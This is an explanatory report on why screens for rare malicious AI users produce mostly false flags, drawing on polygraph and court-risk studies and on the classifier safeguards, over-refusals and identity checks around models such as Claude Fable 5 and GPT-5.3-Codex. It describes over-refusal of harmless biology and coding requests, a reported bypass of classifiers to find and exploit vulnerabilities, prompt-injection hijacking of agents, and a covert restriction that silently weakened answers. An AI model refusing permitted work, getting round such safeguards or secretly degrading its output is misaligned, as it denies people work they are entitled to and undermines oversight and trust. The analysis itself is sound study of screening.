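# False positives in screening for rare malicious users of AI, and what airports, banks and DNA suppliers show about their cost

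## Why most people flagged are harmless when attackers are rare

Companies that sell access to powerful AI models, and the governments that regulate them, worry that a small number of customers might use a model to break into computer networks, make a biological weapon or do comparable harm. Companies use request classifiers, which are programs, usually machine-learning models themselves, that read what users type (and often what the model answers) and block or divert whatever looks dangerous. They also ban accounts whose behaviour looks malicious, and make users prove who they are, and sometimes what they do for a living, before giving them access to riskier capabilities. Governments have proposed, and in places adopted, rules requiring cloud providers to identify and report customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. Firms that make DNA to order compare each order with the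 genes of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, because somebody with a pathogen's design on a computer still needs the physical material.

All of these are screens that search a large, almost entirely harmless population for a few people who mean harm, as airports, banks and counter-intelligence services have done for decades. If those people are rare enough, nearly everyone a screen flags can be harmless even when it classifies nearly everyone correctly.

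### The arithmetic

A screen's performance depends on three rates. The base rate, p, is the share of screened people, requests or orders that are malicious. The detection rate, D, is the share of malicious cases that the screen flags. The false positive rate, F, is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and each of these is a false positive. Most screens score each case and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both D and F.

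A flagged person, or the employee reviewing the flag, cares most about precision, the share of flagged cases that really are malicious. Precision is easy to confuse with the false positive rate. A false positive rate of 0.5% means that the screen flags about 0.5% of harmless people, not that 0.5% of the people it flags are harmless.

To get from one to the other, take N people. Of these, pN are malicious and the screen flags D × pN of them. The other (1 − p)N are harmless and the screen flags F × (1 − p)N. Dividing the true flags by all flags gives Bayes' rule for this case:

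precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Suppose an AI provider has 10 million users, 100 of them malicious, and a very accurate classifier with a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. It flags 99 of the 100 attackers, but also 0.5% of the other 9,999,900 users, or about 50,000 people. Precision is 99 in roughly 50,100, or 0.2%, so the classifier flags about 505 harmless people for every attacker it catches.

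The same rule is easier to use with odds. Before the screen, the odds that a given user is malicious are p to (1 − p), here 1 to 99,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio D/F, which is how many times more often the screen flags a malicious user than a harmless one. The classifier above has a likelihood ratio of 198, so the odds that a flagged user is malicious are still only about 1 to 505.

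*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) used this form to examine the tools US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit violence before trial. At a base rate of 1%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to be right half the time. At 3%, which is more typical of violent re-arrest, it needs about 32, and existing tools seem to reach only 2 to 6. At the example's base rate, it needs 99,999. With detection held at 99%, the provider would have to cut its false positive rate about 500-fold, to around one harmless user in 100,000. Pollanen also proved that recalibration, meaning rescaling the scores to match observed frequencies, does not help, because it leaves people in the same order and so does not change the available trade-offs between D and F.

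### What a second check adds

A second check helps if it brings new evidence. Suppose the provider gives flagged users another test and acts only against those who fail both. Multiplying the two tests' detection rates gives the combined detection rate, and the same goes for their false positive rates. The table continues the example of 10 million users above.

| Screen | Attackers flagged | Harmless users flagged | Precision |
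|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 99 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Plus an independent check, equally good | 98 | 250 | 28% |
| Plus an independent but weaker check (90% detection, 5% false positives) | 89 | 2,500 | 3.4% |
| Plus an equally sensitive check that repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 98 | 25,000 | 0.4% |

The last row is probably the most instructive. If the first check flags a virologist for asking about viral genetics, and the second is another model reading the same question, the second will often make the same mistake, so multiplying the two false positive rates understates how many harmless users fail both. A check on something else, such as who the person is and where they work, is more likely to be independent. That kind of verification also changes the base rate, because verified users are a different population from users in general. Acting only against people who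 fail both checks also misses more attackers, because an attacker can escape by passing either one. If the provider instead acts against anyone who fails either check, it misses almost no attackers but flags nearly 100,000 harmless users.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The standard example comes from lie detectors. The US Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, used polygraph tests to look for spies among its staff, and a National Research Council committee reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This index, which machine-learning papers call AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen spy scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The committee thought 0.90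 was better than any real polygraph screening would achieve. It then calculated the results at two thresholds.

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Everyone who fails | 1,606 | 41 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the first threshold, the department would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies. The second threshold looks better because it classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, but it misses eight of the ten spies, and 39 of the 41 people who fail are loyal. The National Research Council compared this with giving the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, in which case between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty. The committee's calculations showed that the base rate matters far more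 than the test's accuracy or the threshold. Even one spy per 1,000 staff may be too high an estimate. The committee noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history, the same base rate as in the AI example above.

The strict threshold harms loyal people by wrongly flagging them, while the lenient one risks making agencies complacent about anyone who passes. The National Research Council committee found a widespread belief among federal security officials that whoever passed a polygraph was cleared. It observed that doctors sometimes screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but only when the test is much better than a polygraph or a more accurate follow-up exists. The polygraph had no such follow-up, so the committee concluded that if agencies used it for screening at all, a failed test should only prompt a detailed investigation and never count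 as grounds for action against an employee.

The department eventually moved in that direction. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, dates the end of the department's general polygraph screening to 30 October 2006. According to the Service, the number of employees subject to testing fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500.

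### Strong benchmark scores and mostly false alerts

Published scores for AI misuse detectors mostly come from test sets in which attacks are common. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools, and an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in, for example, an e-mail it reads. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

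They then repeated the calculation with detectors they built themselves. One had an AUROC of 0.879, close to what the polygraph committee had assumed. When 2% of sessions were attacks, 7.6% of its alerts were correct, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. When 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts were correct. The detector caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. At those rates, one attack per 100,000 sessions would mean roughly 25,000 false alerts for each true one.

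The mix of harmless sessions mattered about as much. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", the benchmark's harder harmless cases. At the 2% attack rate, the share of flagged sessions that were attacks was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. This is a problem for a provider screening users, because security researchers and biologists produce hard negatives in their normal work.

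One detector, which simply read the text of each session, had an AUROC of 0.999 on one benchmark and flagged no harmless sessions, but on a second benchmark its AUROC fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Abbasi and colleagues traced its success on the first to quirks in how the benchmark's creators had generated their data. These were simple research detectors, so their figures don't show how well the detectors that AI companies run would work. But a published monitor, AlignmentCheck, did little better on precision, even though it ranked sessions well on both benchmarks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision on the two benchmarks was 7% and 10% with an open model, and 5% and 32% with a commercial one.

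The false positive rate also tends to change once real people use the system. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. They set thresholds so that each detector would flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, then tested it on real users' prompts. One detector's false positive rate was between 12% and 27%, depending on which of four small open models it was protecting. At a stricter limit of 1%, a detector with an average AUROC of 0.962 across twelve kinds of jailbreak caught only 17% of them, and no detector that reads a model's internal signals averaged more than 42%. AUROC averages performance over all possible thresholds, including many that no company could accept.

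F1, another popular score, has a related flaw. It is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, and its precision depends on the share of bad cases in the test set. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can tell apart 1,000 paired sequences of actions, ethical and unethical, before the unethical act occurs. The smallest language model tested scored an F1 of 0.667 in each of five subject areas, well ahead of several purpose-built safety models. A monitor that flagged everything would get the same score, because half the sequences are unethical.

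*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoided F1 because misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark built to study it. It measured detection at a false positive rate of up to 10% instead. That is an improvement, but at a 10% rate, screening 10 million harmless users would still flag a million of them. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models on finding malicious or careless insiders in a simulated company's logs, where 106 of 2,904 records were real signs of trouble. Some models with identical scores on their final verdicts differed roughly a hundredfold in how many false alarms they raised on the way to those verdicts.

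### When a false flag is worth it

Low precision does not by itself make a screen a bad one. Whether to flag depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let c be the cost of flagging a harmless person and m the cost of missing a malicious one. Given some evidence about a case, flagging is the better choice when the expected cost of letting it go is larger:

(probability malicious) × m > (probability harmless) × c

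Divide both sides by (probability harmless) × m, and the left side becomes the odds that the case is malicious, which must exceed c/m. By Bayes' rule those odds equal the likelihood ratio of the evidence times p/(1 − p). So the rule is to flag when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (c/m)

The National Research Council described the same approach, borrowed from medical diagnosis. It raises the threshold for flagging when attackers are rare and lowers it when a false flag does little harm compared with a miss. In the example of 10 million users, the screen is worthwhile if a missed attacker does more harm than about 505 false flags. If a false flag means a few minutes' annoyance and a miss might mean an epidemic, the screen easily meets that condition, and annoying 50,000 people may be reasonable.

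A large enough m will justify any screen. Once a miss is counted as more than 99,999 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold drops below a likelihood ratio of 1, and the rule recommends flagging people about whom there is no evidence. If m kept rising, the provider would eventually have to refuse everyone. Providers don't do that, so in practice they must be setting m lower, or c higher, than talk of catastrophe suggests.

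One good reason for a lower m is that it should reflect the harm a block prevents, which can be much smaller than the harm the attacker intends. Some attackers would have failed anyway, and others will get the same help from another provider or from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the maker's controls.

Guesses about p matter just as much. Suppose a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a false flag, and 100 of the 10 million users are malicious. The required likelihood ratio is then 10, and the classifier's is 198, well above it. A sceptic might reply that only 10 users are malicious and that a block prevents just a tenth of the harm, because most attackers go elsewhere. The required ratio is then 1,000, and the same classifier does more harm than good. Both views are plausible, and which is right can't be determined from the classifier's accuracy figures.

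The polygraph committee had the same difficulty with spies, even though court records document some of them. To estimate p, the National Research Council suggested starting with the 139 Americans known to have spied between 1940 and 1994, adding guesses for those caught in secret and those never caught, and dividing by the number of people with access to secrets. It called the harm done by an undetected spy the hardest thing to estimate, since the damage ranged from almost nothing to the loss of agents and invaluable technical information. It advised against a numerical cost-benefit analysis because it saw no scientific basis for measuring, say, laboratory morale and a slightly better chance of catching a saboteur in the same units. Analysts can instead set out the expected consequences of each policy side by side and check whether the preferred choice stays the same under different guesses.

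### What a false flag costs

The cost c is easier to observe than m, though it is really several costs, and they fall on different people. The committee counted the investigation of innocent staff, damage to their civil liberties, lower morale, and good candidates who never apply for fear of failing the test. It also pointed out that a false positive costs less for a job applicant than for an established employee, whose years of specialised knowledge go to waste. In screening for misuse of AI, and in the older kinds of screening that resemble it, the costs that can be measured are mainly these:

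- Delay, while a request, payment, passenger or order waits for somebody to look at it.
- Denial, when the answer is no, or the user gets a less capable model instead.
- Disclosure of personal data, such as identity documents or details of a research project, which people hand over to clear themselves.
- Reviewers' time. At ten minutes each, the 50,000 false flags in the example would take one full-time reviewer more than four years. Reviewers also tend to miss targets that they hardly ever see, a problem familiar from airports.
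- Lost work, when a legitimate user abandons a project or avoids a whole subject.
- Unequal burden, when the false flags fall mostly on one group.

A score can wrongly flag one group more often than another even when nobody intends it. Pollanen modelled two groups with the same 3% rate of violence and a score that counts police records. Because police watch the second group more closely, its peaceful members have more records. The score catches 62.4% of violent people in both groups, but it flags 1.1% of peaceful people in the first and 14.8% in the second. As a result, 64% of the people flagged in the first group are violent, compared with 11% in the second. In data from a Florida county, Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, and 2.9 times the false positive rate for violence. Pollanen offered this as an illustration, not as proof that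 surveillance was the cause. A score that counts how often a user asks about malware or viruses would presumably also wrongly flag more of the people who ask about them for work.

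## The safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies only to a small group of vetted partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The main difference is that Fable 5 has extra classifiers that screen requests. Anthropic retuned them several times over the next five months and publicly explained most of the changes, so outsiders can follow how a company sets and moves a threshold.

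### How the classifiers work

The classifiers are smaller AI models that check requests and replies. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said the new classifiers covered three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a fourth restriction, on building frontier AI models.

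Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds a classifier. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules for which requests the classifier should catch and which it should let through. They prepare training data that follows the rules, train the classifier on it, and test whether it catches what it should and resists jailbreaks. A classifier can therefore block a harmless request either because the rules cover it or because the classifier mistakenly flags a request the rules don't cover.

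When a classifier fires, Fable 5 doesn't answer. In Anthropic's apps, the request goes to the latest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) instead, and the user sees a notice. Developers who call the model from their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have switched on the fallback. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, people testing the model had to search those logs to find out which model had responded.

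Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and it searches past conversations for patterns of misuse. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including that of business customers. Every user loses some privacy as a result, even if their requests never trigger a classifier. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its private questions on Fable 5 because of this data retention.

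### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, which in effect means using a low threshold. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave Fable 5 a much larger margin for cybersecurity than it gave any earlier launch.

The margin catches borderline cases and also limits what jailbreaks can reach. Many jailbreaks shift the boundary only a little, so that an unusual prompt gets just one normally blocked task through. A small shift is enough to reach dangerous requests if the boundary sits right beside them, but if a wide band of probably harmless requests lies in between, the same shift unlocks only requests from that band. The simple rule for when a flag is worth it misses this benefit because it assumes that the detection rate stays the same while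 people try to get round the screen.

The protection looks strong so far. Before launch, outside hackers spent over 1,000 hours trying to break the cybersecurity classifiers for rewards and found no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous requests. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

In July, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish.

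| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, data theft | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems with permission), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other available models can't | Block until the company can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
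| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though the safety margin will catch some |

A single job can fall into more than one of these categories. Taking malware apart is benign but debugging it is prohibited, and a classifier has to distinguish them even though the requests may contain the same code. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, but it prohibits them because attackers gain far more from them. Vulnerability finding is on the list twice because its category depends on what other models can do. As other companies' models improve, the same request could move from high-risk to low-risk.

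### Biology at launch

Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The company was no longer sure that this was enough, so at first Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

The company's reason was that the model had become useful to professionals, including those who might cause harm. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell that carries gene therapies better than specialised protein models did. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. In another test, six teams used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three teams paired a general microbiologist with an AI expert, and the other three each included a plant disease specialist. Two of the generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. Six teams are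 too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the model can partly replace scarce expertise, which worries biosecurity experts.

Users immediately noticed how broad the block was. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported that when journalists at The Verge and Business Insider tried the model, the question "What are mitochondria" and questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms went to Opus 4.8. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, said the classifier fired on practically the first message of new Claude Code sessions. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

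### What "under 5% of sessions" leaves out

Anthropic reported that the safeguards fired, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct flags as well as false ones, but because attackers are so rare, nearly all of the flagged users must have meant no harm.

The average also doesn't show which users are most affected. Suppose that 3% of a million sessions come from biologists and security researchers, and that 90% of their sessions fall back, against 1% of everyone else's. Then 27,000 plus 9,700 sessions fall back, or 3.7% of the total. The company could truthfully report a rate under 5% while the model was close to useless for those specialists. A session rate also counts a session with one fallback the same as a session with fifty, and it goes down when specialists give up on the model.

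Independent testers found that rates varied in the same way. Artificial Analysis, which runs a broad index of AI capabilities, saw fallbacks on about 8% of tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, recorded about 35%. The testing firm Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. When it counted refusals as failures on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93% to 56% and its rank from second to 94th. Difficult science is far more common in these tests than in most people's conversations, so they overstate the burden on an average user, but they are probably a better guide to the burden on a working scientist.

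The classifiers also affected coding. On Terminal-Bench, a test of coding tasks on the command line, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%, so the safeguards removed about two thirds of the new model's advantage over Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software projects, they removed almost none. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he had not yet triggered the classifiers, with one exception.

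### The restriction that users could not see

Unlike the other restrictions, the one on building AI models would at first deliberately weaken Fable 5's answers without any notice to users. The original system card, which the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, listed methods such as altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal signals. It estimated that these would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

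The 0.03% average understates the effect on the affected organisations. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would have touched at least 30% of it. They probably sent much more than average, which would make the share lower, but it was still far higher than 0.03%.

Protest against the hidden restriction began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported objections from open-model researchers and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocked a model that could not help with AI for cancer and went "a bit dumb" on Alzheimer's disease. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* presented his joke as a complaint about biology,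 but it was about the AI side of medical research, which the restriction could have weakened without the researcher knowing.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* said the cybersecurity and biology filters seemed "quite sensitive" and could be frustrating, but that Anthropic was within its rights to use them and told people when they fired. It considered the concealment the damaging part.

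Within two days, Anthropic agreed to stop hiding the restriction. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it said it had hidden the restriction because users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a visible one has to be more robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one can be narrower, with very few false positives, but it called hiding the restriction the wrong trade-off and apologised. The argument about probing is plausible, and a company spokesperson warned that users might now see more false positives. But nobody could check the claim of few false positives, since users who didn't know they had been flagged couldn't complain. According to The Next Web (2026), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said that Fable 5 was degrading its work on GPU inference (running finished models). Anthropic had said it was targeting things like training infrastructure and chip design, so this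 may have been the kind of mistake that a hidden screen makes hard to find. Anthropic kept the restriction, but flagged requests now fall back to an Opus model with a notice.

### A stricter cybersecurity classifier in July

Three days after launch, Anthropic suspended both models because of a US export-control order. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

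Anthropic said the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work inside the safety margin, which weaker public models could also do. If that is right, the company made the classifier flag more ordinary programmers to block something that was hardly dangerous. That is hard to justify by weighing false flags against prevented attacks, but it makes more sense as a way to get the model back on the market, since Anthropic trained the new classifier in close cooperation with the government. The over-99% detection rate is for one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would detect new ones.

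### The August rewrite and later versions

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Over several weeks it had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Users could now ask about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

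If the tests reflect normal use, the 85% figure means Anthropic later decided that Fable 5 could safely answer about 85 of every 100 biology requests it had been turning away under the first classifier. The effect on detection is less clear. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no rate.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. In its system card, Anthropic reported a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable, but it also allowed all users to search source code for vulnerabilities. It reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though more flags than Opus 5. In biology, improving on the launch version of Fable 5 was easy because that version blocked nearly everything. In November, Anthropic said it had further reduced false positives in version 5.2.

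### An outside measurement

Anthropic's figures come from its own tests, and it chooses which ones to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, runs an independent benchmark that measures both kinds of error in biology. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, had 15 specialists with PhDs write 542 prompts in three risk tiers:

- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers the narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as obtaining live dangerous pathogens. Models should refuse these for general users.
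- Biomedical DURC (149 prompts) covers "dual-use research of concern", such as general methods of virus engineering. Models should refuse these for general users but answer verified researchers.
- Related Biology (144 prompts) covers harmless biology, including general or well-known information about risky subjects. Models should always answer these.

One score is the share of prompts from the top two tiers that a model refuses, and the other is the share of harmless prompts that it answers. The researchers ran each prompt ten times on each model. If the provider's system reported a block, that counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. The vote did not depend on whether the answer was correct, so the refusal score does not measure how much real help an attacker would get.

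Across 52 models, the refusal rate for hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) to 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Most models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Claude models, with Sonnet 4.6 lowest at 76.3%. Its mistaken refusals clustered in topics close to the boundary between harmless and hazardous. Claude models were also more likely than other companies' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. The four strictest models, all Claude, still answered up to 83% of the prompts in one high-risk theme.

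One of the two scores can improve with little change in the other. Between May and July, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing about 46% of hazardous prompts to about 74%, while its score on harmless prompts hardly changed. Its refusals also shifted from the model's own replies to blocks by the provider's system, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a classifier.

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives the best outside view of Anthropic's classifiers after Fable 5. It tracked Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. The model answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% by 5 November, while its refusal rate on hazardous prompts stayed near 99%. The increase came from fewer blocks by the provider's system, so Anthropic had apparently retuned the classifiers and not the model.

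The score did improve, but from a very low starting point, roughly half of Sonnet 4.6's. After the improvement, Opus 5.5 refused 99% of hazardous prompts but also 43% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3, up from 1.6 in late October. In early November, xAI's Grok 4.7 refused about 80% of hazardous prompts and no more than about 3% of harmless ones, a ratio of at least 27, though Anthropic would presumably find it unacceptable to let through a fifth of the hazardous prompts. The harmless prompts were deliberately chosen to tend to be close to the boundary with hazardous ones, so ordinary biology questions would give a better ratio for every model.

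### Did broad blocking allow an earlier release?

Anthropic defends the broad launch by saying that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months, while a crude one let people in other fields use it immediately. By this reasoning nobody lost anything, because a biologist whose request was flagged still got Opus 4.8, which had been the company's best generally available model the day before. A false flag did little harm and a miss could have been catastrophic, so even a very imprecise screen was worth running.

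Biologists had reasons to be unimpressed. The launch announcement advertised drug design work in which Mythos 5 had sped up some steps about tenfold, and users of Fable 5 could do almost none of it. The argument also leaves out the option of doing more of the rewriting before launch. It is hard to see why a rule that lets through questions about mitochondria had to wait for live users. Anthropic answers that capable attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, so every exception needs careful testing. It wasn't neglecting the problem, since it had doubled its cybersecurity safeguards staff in the month before launch. But it also had commercial reasons to hurry, because it had confidentially filed for its stock market listing just over a week before launch.

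The better classifier arrived about two months after launch, which fits the company's estimate of the delay. The broad block was probably the better choice for everyone outside biology. The case for it is weaker for biologists, because the benefits went to other people and professional biologists were still waiting after August.

### Errors and deliberate blocks

In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic defined false positives more narrowly than usual, counting only blocked uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Blocking a penetration tester who has a client's written permission is therefore not a false positive, because Anthropic intends to block that work for general users. This helps explain how the company could report both a wider safety margin and fewer false positives for the same model.

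These false positives need different remedies. If a classifier blocks someone who is fixing an ordinary bug, it has misread the request, and better training data should help. The mitochondria question needed new rules, because Anthropic's rules at launch blocked nearly all of biology. Harmless requests in the safety margin get through only if the company moves the threshold, which also lets more attackers through, or finds a classifier that better separates harmless requests from harmful ones.

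None of this helps penetration testers or virologists much. An intruder and a hired tester can send the same words, so no classifier that reads only the request can tell them apart. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful high-risk security work differ in who is doing it and with whose authorisation.

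## Identity checks for security researchers and biologists

If a company can't tell from a request whether the sender is a hired penetration tester or an intruder, it can try to find out who is asking. OpenAI started doing so on 5 February 2026 with Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic has similar programmes for security work and for biology. All of them offer verified access, which means that people who prove who they are, and sometimes what they do, face looser restrictions than everyone else.

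### How Trusted Access for Cyber began

OpenAI launched the programme with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming agent, Codex. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, the level at which its safety policy requires extra safeguards. A model at this level removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target.

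According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High capability. It was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, but OpenAI considered passing necessary, not sufficient. The model only matched its predecessor on one test and scored 90% against 87% on another. OpenAI switched the safeguards on because it couldn't rule out High capability. In terms of the cost rule, it acted on an uncertain guess about the harm from a missed attacker, and its caution led to false flags for programmers.

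OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. Classifiers also sent traffic that looked high-risk to GPT-5.2, an older model that was less capable at hacking. Users who lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex this way could regain it by proving their identity on an OpenAI web page. Companies could ask their OpenAI representative for team-wide access, and researchers who needed still more permissive models could apply to an invite-only programme.

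OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work" because defenders and attackers often make the same requests. The company expected other providers to soon offer many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, and wanted defenders to have OpenAI's models first.

A user on OpenAI's forum wrote in *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud* that an outside company, Persona, handled the identity check, which required a government ID and a video selfie. The user complained that paying $2,400 a year was apparently not enough.

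### The over-flagging of February 2026

Ordinary programmers soon began getting replies from the weaker model. On 12 February a subscriber to OpenAI's Pro plan noticed that Codex had become much slower during the afternoon and felt different. The subscriber turned on logging, found that GPT-5.2 was producing the replies, and posted the log on the forum Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). A later commenter reported the same problem on an account that had already passed the identity check. At least one other user blamed a bug that OpenAI had since fixed.

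OpenAI started the rerouting before the notices were ready, so many people were not told about it. *Cyber Safety*, its guidance for Codex users, said that a test version of the command-line tool displayed a notice and that the company's other products would do so within days.

OpenAI also wrote there that it expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic". That forecast, like Anthropic's averages for Fable 5, doesn't give the share of users affected. If each developer sends 200 requests a month and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of requests at random, about 18% of developers get at least one false flag in the month.

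What happens to those developers depends on whether OpenAI acts against the request or the account. In February it mostly acted against accounts. According to Daniel Vaughan's blog post *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute everything a user sent until the user verified their identity or the restriction lapsed. Waiting for repeated flags is sensible if the mistakes are random. In that case, if two flags in a month trigger the restriction, fewer than 2% of the developers in the example would be restricted.

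But the mistakes aren't random. Vaughan listed login code, code that reads network traffic, and security tests among the common triggers. If the classifier wrongly flags one in 50 requests from a developer who writes login code all day, that developer has about a 91% chance of two or more flags in a month. The repeated flags add little evidence of misuse, because the classifier is making the same mistake each time. In April, users also reported odder flags, while tidying up the interface of a program that downloads videos and while preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition. OpenAI staff told one of them that the report would help tune the classifier.

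OpenAI said in its February guidance that it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases, because joining Trusted Access might not suit everyone. It has partly done so. For GPT-5.6, a later model, OpenAI describes a message that tells users their request needs additional safety checks, which can take extra time, and lets them retry with a faster but less capable model. This is milder than losing access to the model, but whether the message appears still depends partly on "recent activity on your account". Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, reported in August that flags persisted from one session to the next. The rule is stricter for developers who use OpenAI's programming interface. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity.

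### More tiers, and what stays blocked

In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its then-current model trained to refuse fewer security tasks, for vetted security firms and researchers. By 7 May OpenAI had three levels of access, described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

| Level | Intended for | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Standard |
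| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders reviewing code, analysing malware or testing patches | Fewer classifier blocks |
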